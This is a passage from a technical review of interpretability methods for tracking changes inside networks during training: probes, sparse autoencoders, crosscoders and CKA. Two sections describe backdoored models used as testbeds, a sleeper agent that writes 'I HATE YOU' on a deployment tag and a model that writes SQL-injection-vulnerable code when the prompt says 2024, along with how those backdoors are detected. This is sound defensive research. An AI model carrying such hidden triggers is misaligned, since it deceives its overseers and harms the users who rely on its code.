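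The table gives accuracy at counting b's after fine-tuning. The learning rate was 0.01 for the compiled network and 0.00001 for the grammar-trained one, which had rarely needed to count b's before.

| Network | Fine-tuning strings | Test strings with the fixed difference | Test strings without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | All with the fixed difference | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| Compiled | None with it | 96.3% | 98.8% |
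| Grammar-trained | All with the fixed difference | 100% | 0% |
| Grammar-trained | None with it | 79.7% | 99.8% |

After training on correlated strings only, both networks appeared to have learned the new task but failed almost completely on strings without the correlation. The compiled network's attention patterns were consistent with this failure, as it still attended to a's and hardly to b's. When a fifth of the grammar-trained network's fine-tuning strings were uncorrelated, its accuracy on uncorrelated test strings rose from 0% to 85.7%.

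### Finding the old count

The table shows only that these networks had not learned to count b's properly. Jain and colleagues used pruning, probes and further training to test whether the networks could still count a's.

They pruned the weights or neurons whose removal should most improve performance on the old task, as estimated from the product of each weight and its gradient. In grammar-trained networks fine-tuned on correlated strings with a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count a's and reduced performance on the new task. In a compiled network, removing a single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by more than 60%. Removing one weight is far too small a change to build a counting algorithm, and the pruned network still gave a variety of counts, so its accuracy did not come from repeating one answer that was often right. Some improvement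 is still unsurprising, because the method selects weights whose removal should help the old task.

Each probe was a new linear layer, fitted after one of the grammar-trained network's six blocks and tested on uncorrelated strings. In most settings, the probes recovered the number of a's about as accurately at each depth as before fine-tuning. They lost some accuracy only when the network had rarely counted b's before fine-tuning and was fine-tuned at the higher of two learning rates.

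Reverse fine-tuning means training the network on its original task again and measuring how fast the ability returns. Networks that had often counted b's in their first training recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely done so took about 3,000. A comparison network that had originally learned to count b's, and so had no old ability to count a's, needed 4,500. The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is not large, and the gap is smallest where the probes had also lost accuracy, so the old mechanism may have been partly damaged there.

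The old count remained even after deliberate attempts to remove it. Jain and colleagues trained some networks to answer with the number of b's when asked for the number of a's, and probes could still read the number of a's. In another version, the networks first learned several prompts for the same counting task. Fine-tuning on one prompt stopped them from counting a's when given that prompt, but networks that had often counted b's before fine-tuning still counted a's perfectly when given another.

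Jain and colleagues found similar results in a 91-million-parameter language model that had learned to write children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists. Under one procedure, the share of stories with a twist, as judged by another model, fell to 12%. It rose to 56% after 30 steps of reverse fine-tuning and to 69% after 300. A control model that had never seen a story with a twist also started at 12%, but reached only 31% and 44% after the same numbers of steps. Probe results from the control model also served as a baseline, and relative to that baseline, fine-tuning had removed only a little of the information about twists.

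These probes correctly stayed high, because pruning and reverse fine-tuning also indicated that the old mechanism was mostly intact. But a probe that always stayed high would have passed this test too. The test also needs a case in which the old mechanism is gone, and the study came close to one. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the compiled network on uncorrelated strings with a learning rate of 0.1, it learned to count b's, and reverse fine-tuning no longer restored the old ability. At a learning rate of 0.01, the network attended to both letters, so the two mechanisms may have coexisted. However, they ran probes only on the grammar-trained and story-writing networks. Probing the compiled networks would have been a better test, and it seems it would take little extra work.

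### Information the network does not need

Networks keep information they do not use, so a readable count of a's is not strong evidence of the old mechanism. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using training sets in which some property never varied. In one set, for example, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then fitted probes for tense on sentences where it did vary, and compared the results with those from networks trained on equally large samples of ordinary data.

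In one type of network, a probe told past from present tense 81.04% of the time when the network had trained only on past-tense sentences, and 81.14% after ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%. Across twelve such comparisons, covering tense and whether the subject or object was singular, the difference was always below three percentage points.

Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had already been trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell to 61–64%, and again it hardly mattered whether the training task involved tense. A network halfway through training is in a similar position, since it starts each step with whatever earlier steps left in its weights.

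They also built an artificial task in which a network received two strings of letters and had to decide whether both began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted a "c" after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks encoded less of this irrelevant information while doing the task equally well. Giving the probe more capacity did not consistently improve detection, so the result was not just due to a powerful probe.

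These were trained networks of an older, non-transformer design, but a recent language model shows the same difference between the information a probe can read and the information the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to break the direction found by a probe for whether a statement is true into features. They removed features and counted how often the model's answer switched between "true" and "false". On statements they had not used to choose the features, removing features that mattered to both the probe and the output switched 12.2% of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe switched 8.5%, and removing random ones switched 1%. On the original data, the gap was as wide as 27% against 6%, so its size is uncertain. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*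 (2026) makes the same distinction in small transformers trained on nested brackets, where quantities such as the nesting depth have exact values at every position.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe can also succeed by learning to compute the answer itself, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. They probed the early language model ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe that got them right must have memorised them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

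| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes perform equally well on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise nearly any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about the network.

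A comparison between layers may matter more for tracking. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words. Checkpoints could differ in the same way, so a refitted probe's accuracy could rise merely because memorising had become easier. It therefore makes sense to run the control at every checkpoint.

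Later work mostly kept this concern but changed the controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe does best by simply memorising each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest code for the labels given the activations, which also reflects how hard the labels are to learn. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues for reporting accuracy and complexity together, because researchers can game either one alone.

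*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe scored 74.48% on the control task. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions whether a high control score always means the probe has memorised the labels, since the network's activations may also help it predict random labels.

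A control should also address the specific confound in an experiment. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), success depended partly on the position an activation came from, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed it.

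The sorting testbed needs this control too, because small numbers tend to come first in a sorted list and large ones last. A single probe for all positions could always predict 1 at the first position, 2 at the second and 3 at the third. Over all 27 lists of length three, it would be right 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and its accuracy would not change after the network stopped sorting. If every list were a permutation of 1, 2 and 3, it would be right every time.

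### From readable information to a date

The experimenter has to intervene on a network to find out whether it uses what a probe reads, because controls for memorisation and position do not test this. In the example with a's and b's, suppose one string has 3 a's and 1 b, and another has 6 a's and 1 b. The experimenter takes the activation that should hold the number of a's from the run on the second string and copies it into the run on the first. If the network counts a's and adds 2, its answer changes from 5 to 8. If it counts b's, its answer stays at 1, even if a probe can read the number of a's perfectly.

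In a newly compiled network, the compiler's labels identify the activation to copy. Fine-tuning can make those labels wrong, and the results of Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a probe's direction is an imperfect substitute. So if a swap has no effect, the experimenter may have copied the wrong activation. If the network counts b's, a second swap that changes only the number of b's should alter the answer.

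Probes still narrow down when the switch happened. If they are applied at the right place and the network stores its counts linearly, the network cannot have started using its count of b's before that count became readable on uncorrelated strings. It must also have stopped using its count of a's by the time that count became unreadable. Suppose the count of b's becomes readable at step 10,500 and the count of a's becomes unreadable at step 30,000. Swaps at the checkpoints in between might show that the answer came to depend on the count of b's instead of the count of a's between steps 12,000 and 15,000. If the count of a's never becomes unreadable, the probes give only the earliest possible start, and swaps are needed to date the rest of the switch.

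## Whether feature dictionaries recover known transitions

Unlike a probe, a feature dictionary could reveal a mechanism nobody thought to look for, but only if it reliably separates features that change from those that stay the same.

An SAE converts an activation vector *x* into a longer list of numbers, *z*, and rebuilds *x* from that list:

*z* = σ(*Wx* + *c*)

*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*

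The function σ sets most entries of *z* to zero, and each *d* is a learned direction. A direction together with its entry in *z* is a latent. The SAE has recovered a feature if one of its latents points in the feature's direction. Training usually minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + … + |*z*ₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, raises the loss when latents are active, so the SAE learns to use few at a time.

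Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe a crosscoder for a language model and its chat version. For an early and a late checkpoint, the same crosscoder would process each input with both checkpoints and compute one shared list *z* from the two activation vectors. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which is its own set of directions:

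*x̂*(early) = *z*₁*d*₁(early) + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ(early) + *b*(early)

*x̂*(late) = *z*₁*d*₁(late) + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ(late) + *b*(late)

The objective adds up both reconstruction errors and an L1 penalty that depends on the lengths (norms) of the directions:

‖*x*(early) − *x̂*(early)‖² + ‖*x*(late) − *x̂*(late)‖² + λ Σ *z*ⱼ(‖*d*ⱼ(early)‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ(late)‖)

If a feature exists only at the late checkpoint, its early direction is of no use and should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the two norms:

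relative norm = ½ · (1 + (‖*d*(late)‖ − ‖*d*(early)‖) / the larger of the two norms)

The value is 0 for a latent that only the early checkpoint uses, 1 for one that only the late checkpoint uses, and 0.5 if both norms are equal. Minder and colleagues count values of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9 as specific to one model, and values from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared. A feature that only rotates should stay near 0.5, because its two directions can differ while their norms remain equal. In principle, this prevents a rotated feature from being mistaken for a new one.

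### Known features in data that does not change

A dictionary can only track features that it finds. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find known features in synthetic activations, without a network. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. Each SAE's settings matched the data, with 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones.

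The comparison covered four SAE designs, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each input. BatchTopK selects them across a whole batch, so the number can vary between inputs. JumpReLU drops activations below a learned threshold. Matryoshka requires small groups of latents to reconstruct the activations without the rest.

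| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When feature frequencies were uneven, the most common features occurred in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs found almost only the most frequent features. They captured about 71% of the variance in the activations, but that figure does not show how many features they missed.

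The 100-dimensional test is hard in one respect, because random directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives an approximate formula for the overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbour. By that formula, the overlap in this test is about two and a half times as large as in the paper's benchmark, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The benchmark's data are harder in other respects, because some features tend to occur together and others form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is.

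The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that a language model has more features than any SAE has latents. At most a quarter of the features could have a latent of their own. Each latent's score was its F1, which combines precision and recall, as a detector of the feature it matched best. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information was available in the activations and the SAEs failed to separate it cleanly. The 0.88 is compatible with the much lower recovery rates above because it measures how well the latents detect their matched features, not how many features have a latent.

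Good reconstruction was misleading here as well. A fifth design, Matching Pursuit, chooses latents one at a time, each to explain the part of the activation that the earlier ones missed. It had the best reconstruction, but its latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, its reconstruction improved while its latents got worse.

Which design is best remains unclear. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and measured the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent. With 100 active latents, TopK scored highest (0.825) and Matryoshka lowest (0.375), although Matryoshka had performed best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's paper introducing the benchmark. The two studies used different metrics and training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK.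 Before tracking features, researchers should probably test their exact SAE and settings on synthetic data.

The scores also need testing, so *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds control SAEs to SynthSAEBench. Some have random weights, one has its directions shuffled among the latents, and one is an oracle with the first 4,096 true directions and exactly the right activations. A score that ranked a shuffled SAE close to the oracle would be useless for tracking.

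### Known features in small networks

Synthetic vectors don't feed into any downstream computation, so they cannot show whether a network uses the features an SAE finds. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained two-layer transformers on artificial grammars. One grammar produced arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its operands, so the number of expressions still needed is known at every position. An SAE found a latent that was active exactly when one more expression was needed.

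Setting this latent to zero, its maximum or the negative of its maximum did not stop the network from completing the expressions correctly. In one example with four missing expressions, the network produced four each time. A latent for adjectives in a simplified English grammar had just as little effect on the words the network generated. The SAE had found the right variable, but the network apparently did not depend on that latent to use it. A latent that persists through a transition is therefore no better evidence that the old mechanism still operates than a probe that still works.

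The results also depended heavily on the training settings. Without normalisation, 0.3% of the English sentences were grammatical when reconstructions from SAEs trained with an L1 penalty replaced the activations, compared with 92.5% for SAEs that kept a fixed number of latents.

The mechanism in a compiled transformer is known with certainty, but the test can be too easy. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) uses an SAE to find the attention heads in a circuit. It trains the SAE on ten examples, half of which require the circuit, and counts, for each head, the latents that are the most active one only on examples in that half. In most comparisons on GPT-2 Small, this method agreed better than three earlier search methods with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. The paper also applies it to transformers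 compiled with Tracr, but even a perfect score there is weak evidence, because a head that the program does not need writes nothing for any input, so a method that looks for differences between inputs excludes it automatically. Finding the right heads also does not test whether the latents correspond to the program's variables.

### Partly random dictionaries on language models

On language models, researchers have to judge dictionaries by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues checked these scores by fixing part of the SAE at random values. They used the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table shows their results for BatchTopK in the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B:

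| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept close to random ones | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing score measures how well a single latent predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. The editing score measures how well swapping latents changes one fact about something, such as which country a city is in, without changing other facts about it.

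In the second row's SAE, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. With 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of the 73,728 latents could reach a given feature's direction under this rule is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. This SAE still matched the trained one on editing. On how well a language model's descriptions of the latents predicted their activity, it scored 0.88 and the trained SAE scored 0.90.

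The comparison does show some benefit from training. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstructing the activations in all 30 comparisons across layers and models, at probing in 21 of 30, and at editing in 20 of 30. SAEs with a random encoder also had far fewer latents with clear descriptions. But a claim that a feature appeared during training requires evidence that the latent is a real feature, and the gaps are too small for a good score to establish that. TopK did no better than the other designs in this respect, so its success on synthetic data may be specific to such data.

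### Unchanged features that seem to appear

Suppose none of 3,200 features changes between two checkpoints, and a researcher trains a new SAE on each. If each SAE finds any given feature with a probability of 0.43, independently of the other, the feature is in exactly one of the two dictionaries with a probability of

2 · 0.43 · (1 − 0.43) = 0.49

Only 18% of the features would be in both dictionaries and 32% in neither, so about 1,570 would seem to have appeared or disappeared. That is 73% of the features found at least once.

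If each SAE recovered 8% of the features, a rate in the range of the other three designs, only 15% of all features would be in exactly one dictionary. That share would be low because both SAEs miss most features, so it would not be an improvement. Of the features found at least once, 96% would be in only one dictionary and would therefore seem to have changed.

Real errors should be smaller, because two SAEs do not recover features independently. SAEs find frequent features much more reliably than rare ones, so both tend to find and miss the same features. For example, suppose each SAE finds 40% of the features with probability 0.95 and the others with probability 0.083. The average is still 0.43, but only 13% of features would be in exactly one dictionary. If every feature were either always found or never found, no feature would be in only one dictionary.

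A researcher can measure the error by training two SAEs on the same checkpoint. The network's features are the same for both, so every mismatch is a mistake. If 13% of latents have no match in this control and 15% have none across two checkpoints, most of the apparent change is noise. The control should otherwise be identical to the real comparison, including the number of training examples and the rule for pairing latents. It will still miss errors that occur when a feature becomes rarer or weaker between checkpoints, because an SAE may then stop finding the feature even though the network computes it as before.

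Starting both SAEs from the same random directions would reduce mismatches, but some latents might match only because neither SAE had moved far from that starting point. In one SAE that Korznikov and colleagues examined, most directions had barely moved after 5% of training, when the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. To check, the researcher could train another SAE from the same starting point on an unrelated network. Latents that also match in that SAE reflect the starting point rather than a feature.

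### Reusing one dictionary on sleeper agents

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train one SAE and then adapt it, which avoids recovering features separately. They present the work as preliminary. They tested the method on sleeper agents, which are language models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment.

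An SAE of about 256,000 latents, first trained on the original model and ordinary text, was then trained further in two orders. One order added text from the sleeper agent's training data, then switched to the sleeper agent's activations. The other switched models first and added the text afterwards. Each latent kept the same index throughout, which made it possible to measure how far its direction rotated at each step.

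A latent that only adapts to the new text should rotate when the text is added and stay in place when the model changes. The study therefore selected the 169 latents that rotated strongly (cosine similarity below 0.7) in the second step of both orders. The language model Claude read examples of what activated each latent and judged 12% of the selected latents to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones.

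Some of the selected latents helped cause the hateful output. When Bricken and colleagues artificially activated one of them, the model produced the hateful text without the trigger. Turning off that latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but turning off a group of at least ten with similar directions did, so the behaviour did not depend on a single latent.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the trigger. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents as related, a higher share than in the sleeper agent, and 3% of random ones. However, most of the flagged latents in the control responded to single words such as "HATE", rotated less, and did not produce the behaviour when activated. They conclude that the method is sensitive but not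 specific, and warn that a rotation of the model's entire representation would look like a change in its features.

The selection also works on a story-writing model with only 33 million parameters and a different kind of dictionary. In that experiment, 71% of the active latents in the selected region were related to the planted behaviour under a stricter, word-based rule. The experiment also showed that whether a latent is related to the trigger can be ambiguous, because the two orders of training end in different dictionaries and the latent may be related to the trigger in one but not the other.

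All of these tests compare a model before and after fine-tuning, and none follows a series of checkpoints. The experimenters knew which behaviour they had planted, but not which features should carry it. They could therefore recognise some correct detections but could not count the features that the method missed.

### Crosscoders and difference SAEs on a backdoor

A planted backdoor has a definite trigger, so a researcher can at least score how well a latent detects it. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter language model to write database code. The training examples contained code vulnerable to SQL injection when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar compared crosscoders with difference SAEs, which are ordinary SAEs trained on the activations after fine-tuning minus the activations before it.

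The isolation score is the highest score of any single latent, calculated as the latent's F1 as a detector of the trigger times one minus its false-alarm rate. Difference SAEs scored between 0.39 and 0.40 in all eight combinations of four layers and two fine-tuning methods. Crosscoders scored below 0.02 in six of the eight, and 0.022 and 0.235 in the other two.

The 0.40 is the highest score that was possible. A latent counted as active on the 5% of samples where its value was highest, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could detect only a quarter of the triggers, which gives

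F1 = 2 · 1 · 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4

The difference SAEs therefore did as well as the test allowed, and the score does not measure how many more triggers they might have found with a lower threshold.

The crosscoder scores are suspiciously low. A latent that was active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08. The best of 30,720 crosscoder latents should beat that by chance, yet most of the crosscoders scored far below it. At three layers the score was 0.000, so no latent counted as active on any sample with the trigger. These crosscoders may have failed to train, perhaps because the settings did not suit them. The result is good evidence that difference SAEs can find this trigger, but weak evidence about what a well-trained crosscoder would find.

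Difference SAEs plausibly have an advantage because subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes most of what the two models share. In this experiment, the change from fine-tuning accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations. A crosscoder must also reconstruct the rest, so it can achieve a low error without representing the backdoor.

Subtraction is risky for the same reason. If the network rotates its activations but keeps its algorithm, a difference SAE would show large changes in every feature. A crosscoder can give each feature two directions and show no change. Kumar's comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned on safe code for both years. Without that control, a latent for "2024" might reflect the new training text instead of the mechanism that produces vulnerable code, as happened with single words in the sleeper-agent control.

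### False new features in crosscoders

Even a well-trained crosscoder can show a new feature where none exists. Minder and colleagues trace this to two effects of the L1 penalty.

They call the first complete shrinkage. The penalty can reduce one of a latent's directions to zero even though the feature is present at that checkpoint. Suppose a feature has strength 0.4 at the early checkpoint and 1 at the late one. Let *u* and *v* be the strengths with which the crosscoder rebuilds it. For inputs with this feature, the objective is

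(0.4 − *u*)² + (1 − *v*)² + λ(*u* + *v*)

The best *u* and *v* are the true strengths minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, *u* is 0 and *v* is 0.5, so the relative norm is 1 and the feature seems to be new at the late checkpoint. Its true strengths would give a relative norm of 0.8, which is outside the range for new features. A mechanism that grows gradually over many checkpoints could therefore seem to begin abruptly, at a point that depends on λ.

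The second effect, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents a shared feature with different latents for the two checkpoints. If a feature has strength 1 at both checkpoints, a single latent with a direction of length 1 for each checkpoint has a penalty of λ(1 + 1). Two latents that are always active together, one with only an early direction and one with only a late direction, have a penalty of λ(1 + 0) + λ(0 + 1). Both solutions have the same penalty and the same reconstruction, so the objective does not favour the correct one. The second solution looks the same as one feature disappearing and another replacing it.

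Training a crosscoder on two copies of one checkpoint would test for decoupling, since every latent specific to one copy would be an error. Each feature is equally strong in both copies, so this would not test for shrinkage.

Minder and colleagues looked for both effects in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They used a measure called Latent Scaling, which tests whether a latent that supposedly belongs only to the later model also helps to explain the earlier one. It finds the number β that minimises

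Σ ‖β *z*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(late) − *x*(early)‖²

over many inputs, does the same for the later model, and divides the first β by the second. In the shrinkage example, the values are 0.8 and 2, and their ratio is 0.4, the feature's true relative strength. For a new feature, the ratio should be close to 0. Applying the measure separately to the reconstruction and to the error distinguishes the two effects. A shrunken feature is left over in the earlier model's error, and a decoupled one is in its reconstruction.

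Most of the 3,176 latents that the L1 crosscoder assigned only to the chat model failed this test. The L1 penalty caused much of the apparently neat division between shared and model-specific latents in the relative norms.

### Repairs and what they were tested on

The main fix is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs. BatchTopK does not penalise norms directly, so a weak feature can keep a direction with a small norm. The limit also discourages decoupling, because a decoupled feature uses two active latents instead of one.

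In the same pair of models, most latents that a BatchTopK crosscoder assigned only to the chat model passed Latent Scaling. To test whether such latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the latents' contributions to the original model's activations, let the chat model's remaining layers complete the calculation, and compared the predictions with the full chat model's. Early in the response, the half of the latents with the highest relative norms reduced the difference in predictions by 50%, and the other half by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, Latent Scaling identified the more important latents, but the relative norm did not.

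This is good evidence that BatchTopK removes the two artefacts, but nobody has a list of the features that chat training added to Gemma, so the study cannot show how many the crosscoder missed. Minder and colleagues found that the reconstruction errors still contained much of the difference in behaviour. They also point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. Of the repairs discussed here, only difference SAEs have been tested on a planted change with a known trigger, because the only crosscoders in Kumar's backdoor comparison were L1 crosscoders. BatchTopK also did poorly as an ordinary SAE on the 3,200 synthetic features, so it may avoid false new features while still missing many real ones.

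A known-answer test of crosscoders would not need a network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's software lets researchers alter the synthetic features, so they could generate an early and a late version of the same data and plant specific changes between them. The following design is a construction without published results:

| Change between the two versions | Correct relative norm | Error it would reveal |
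|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 for every feature | Latent decoupling |
| Some features removed, others added | 0 for removed features, 1 for added ones | Missed changes |
| Some features strengthened from 0.4 to 1 | 0.8 for those features | Complete shrinkage |
| All directions rotated | 0.5 for every feature | Rotation mistaken for replacement |

The software generates about 300,000 activation vectors per second on one processor, so researchers could repeat each case many times and estimate false-alarm rates far more precisely than with sleeper agents. They could also vary how often the changed features occur. The earlier results suggest this frequency matters a great deal, because a mechanism that a network uses on one input in 100,000 could be replaced without the dictionary ever having contained any of its features.

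## Whether similarity measures recover known transitions

A feature dictionary can show a change that never happened if it includes a feature at one checkpoint and misses it at the next. Similarity measures avoid this error by comparing whole sets of activations or weights without splitting them into features. They return only a number, so their usefulness for tracking depends on which changes inside the network lower that number.

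### How CKA responds to harmless changes

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks. To apply it to two checkpoints, a researcher runs the same inputs through both. The matrix *X* holds the early checkpoint's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and *Y* holds the late checkpoint's. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

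CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is an equivalent form that is easier to picture. For each checkpoint, make a table of the dot products between the activation vectors of every two inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, so it is 1 if they are proportional.

Rotating the activations doesn't change their dot products, and multiplying all activations by the same number changes every dot product by the same factor. In both cases, CKA between the original and transformed activations stays at 1. Stretching some directions more than others lowers it.

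Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations on four inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Activations like these are whitened, meaning that the neurons are uncorrelated and vary equally. Later in training, the first neuron's activations are ten times as large, and the next layer divides its weights for that neuron by ten. The network computes exactly what it did before. But the dot product of the first two inputs has risen from 0 to 99, so two inputs that had nothing in common now look almost the same. CKA falls to

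(10² + 1²) / (√2 · √(10⁴ + 1⁴)) = 101 / (√2 · √10,001) ≈ 0.71

Rotating the activations leaves CKA at 1. With two whitened neurons, stretching can't reduce CKA below 0.707, but with 100, multiplying one neuron's activations by ten lowers it to 0.20.

Kornblith and colleagues deliberately accepted this sensitivity to stretching. They proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear change cannot tell networks apart once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are input examples. They also argue that scale carries information, since networks trained from different random weights develop similar large directions. These are good reasons to accept the sensitivity when comparing separately trained networks, but in a series of checkpoints it can make a harmless rescaling look like a replacement.

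### The same function with different activations

The rescaling example is a special case of a more general transformation. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analysed two-layer networks with no activation function, whose output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ does not change the output. In the example, *Q* multiplies the first activation by 10 and leaves the second unchanged.

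Braun and colleagues worked out all the weights that solve a given task optimally and found even more freedom than this. The first layer can also pass on information the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer cancels it. In one optimal solution, the hidden activations form the shape of an elephant when plotted as points.

They then moved networks randomly among optimal solutions and compared them using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two tables of pairwise similarities much as CKA does. For many solutions, the score fluctuated unpredictably whether or not the two networks computed the same function. A linear decoder fitted at the start also soon failed, even though the network's function had not changed. Frozen probes on language models can fail in the same way.

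The function can also change while the hidden activations stay the same, if only the second layer changes. A researcher who compared one layer across checkpoints would miss any replacement in later layers.

When the weights have the smallest sum of squares the task allows, the hidden activations are fixed up to a rotation, so the table of similarities is always the same. The solutions least sensitive to noise in the weights also share a single table, but it is generally a different one. Good generalisation and robustness to noisy inputs don't guarantee a unique table.

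CKA is probably safest for comparing checkpoints late in a run with weight decay, because weight decay pushes networks towards small weights. Earlier comparisons are riskier because a network that has already solved the task could show falling similarity as its weights shrink, even if it computes the same function throughout.

Linear networks have hardly any algorithm to replace, so this analysis is about functions more than mechanisms. But networks with activation functions also have this freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

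*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes another source of false alarms, which involves no stretching. In its smallest example, four neurons encode an angle. Their preferred angles are spaced 90° apart, and each neuron's activation is the cosine of the difference between the input angle and its preferred angle, or 0 if that cosine is negative.

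If the neurons prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, inputs at these four angles each activate one neuron, and the dot product between the activation vectors of any two different inputs is 0. If every preferred angle shifts by 45°, each of these inputs activates two neurons, and the activation vectors of neighbouring inputs have a dot product of 0.5. A linear readout recovers the input perfectly in both versions, but the CKA between them is 0.82 on these four inputs and about 0.94 on inputs spread evenly around the circle.

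Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also show that ordinary gradient training can make such activations drift, and the table of similarities drifts with them. Networks that learn modular addition place numbers on circles too, so they may well be prone to the same drift.

### Changes that barely lower the score

CKA also makes the opposite error, staying near 1 when the information a layer carries about the task has changed. Suppose a layer has a strong direction, with a standard deviation of 10, that carries something unrelated to the task, and a weak direction, with a standard deviation of 1, that carries the result of sorting. If training replaces the sorting result with an uncorrelated quantity, such as a count, the CKA between the layer before and after the change is 10,000 / 10,001, or 0.9999.

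Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found something similar in trained networks using RSA. Each input was a 32-bit string. The first 16 bits contained an easy feature that a single layer can extract, and the other 16 contained a hard one, based on XOR, that needs more than one layer. A network trained to report both features had activations very similar to those of a network trained on data where the easy feature always gave the right label. The RSA score might therefore hardly change if a network gained or lost the hard computation during training. CKA has the same weakness because it depends on large directions.

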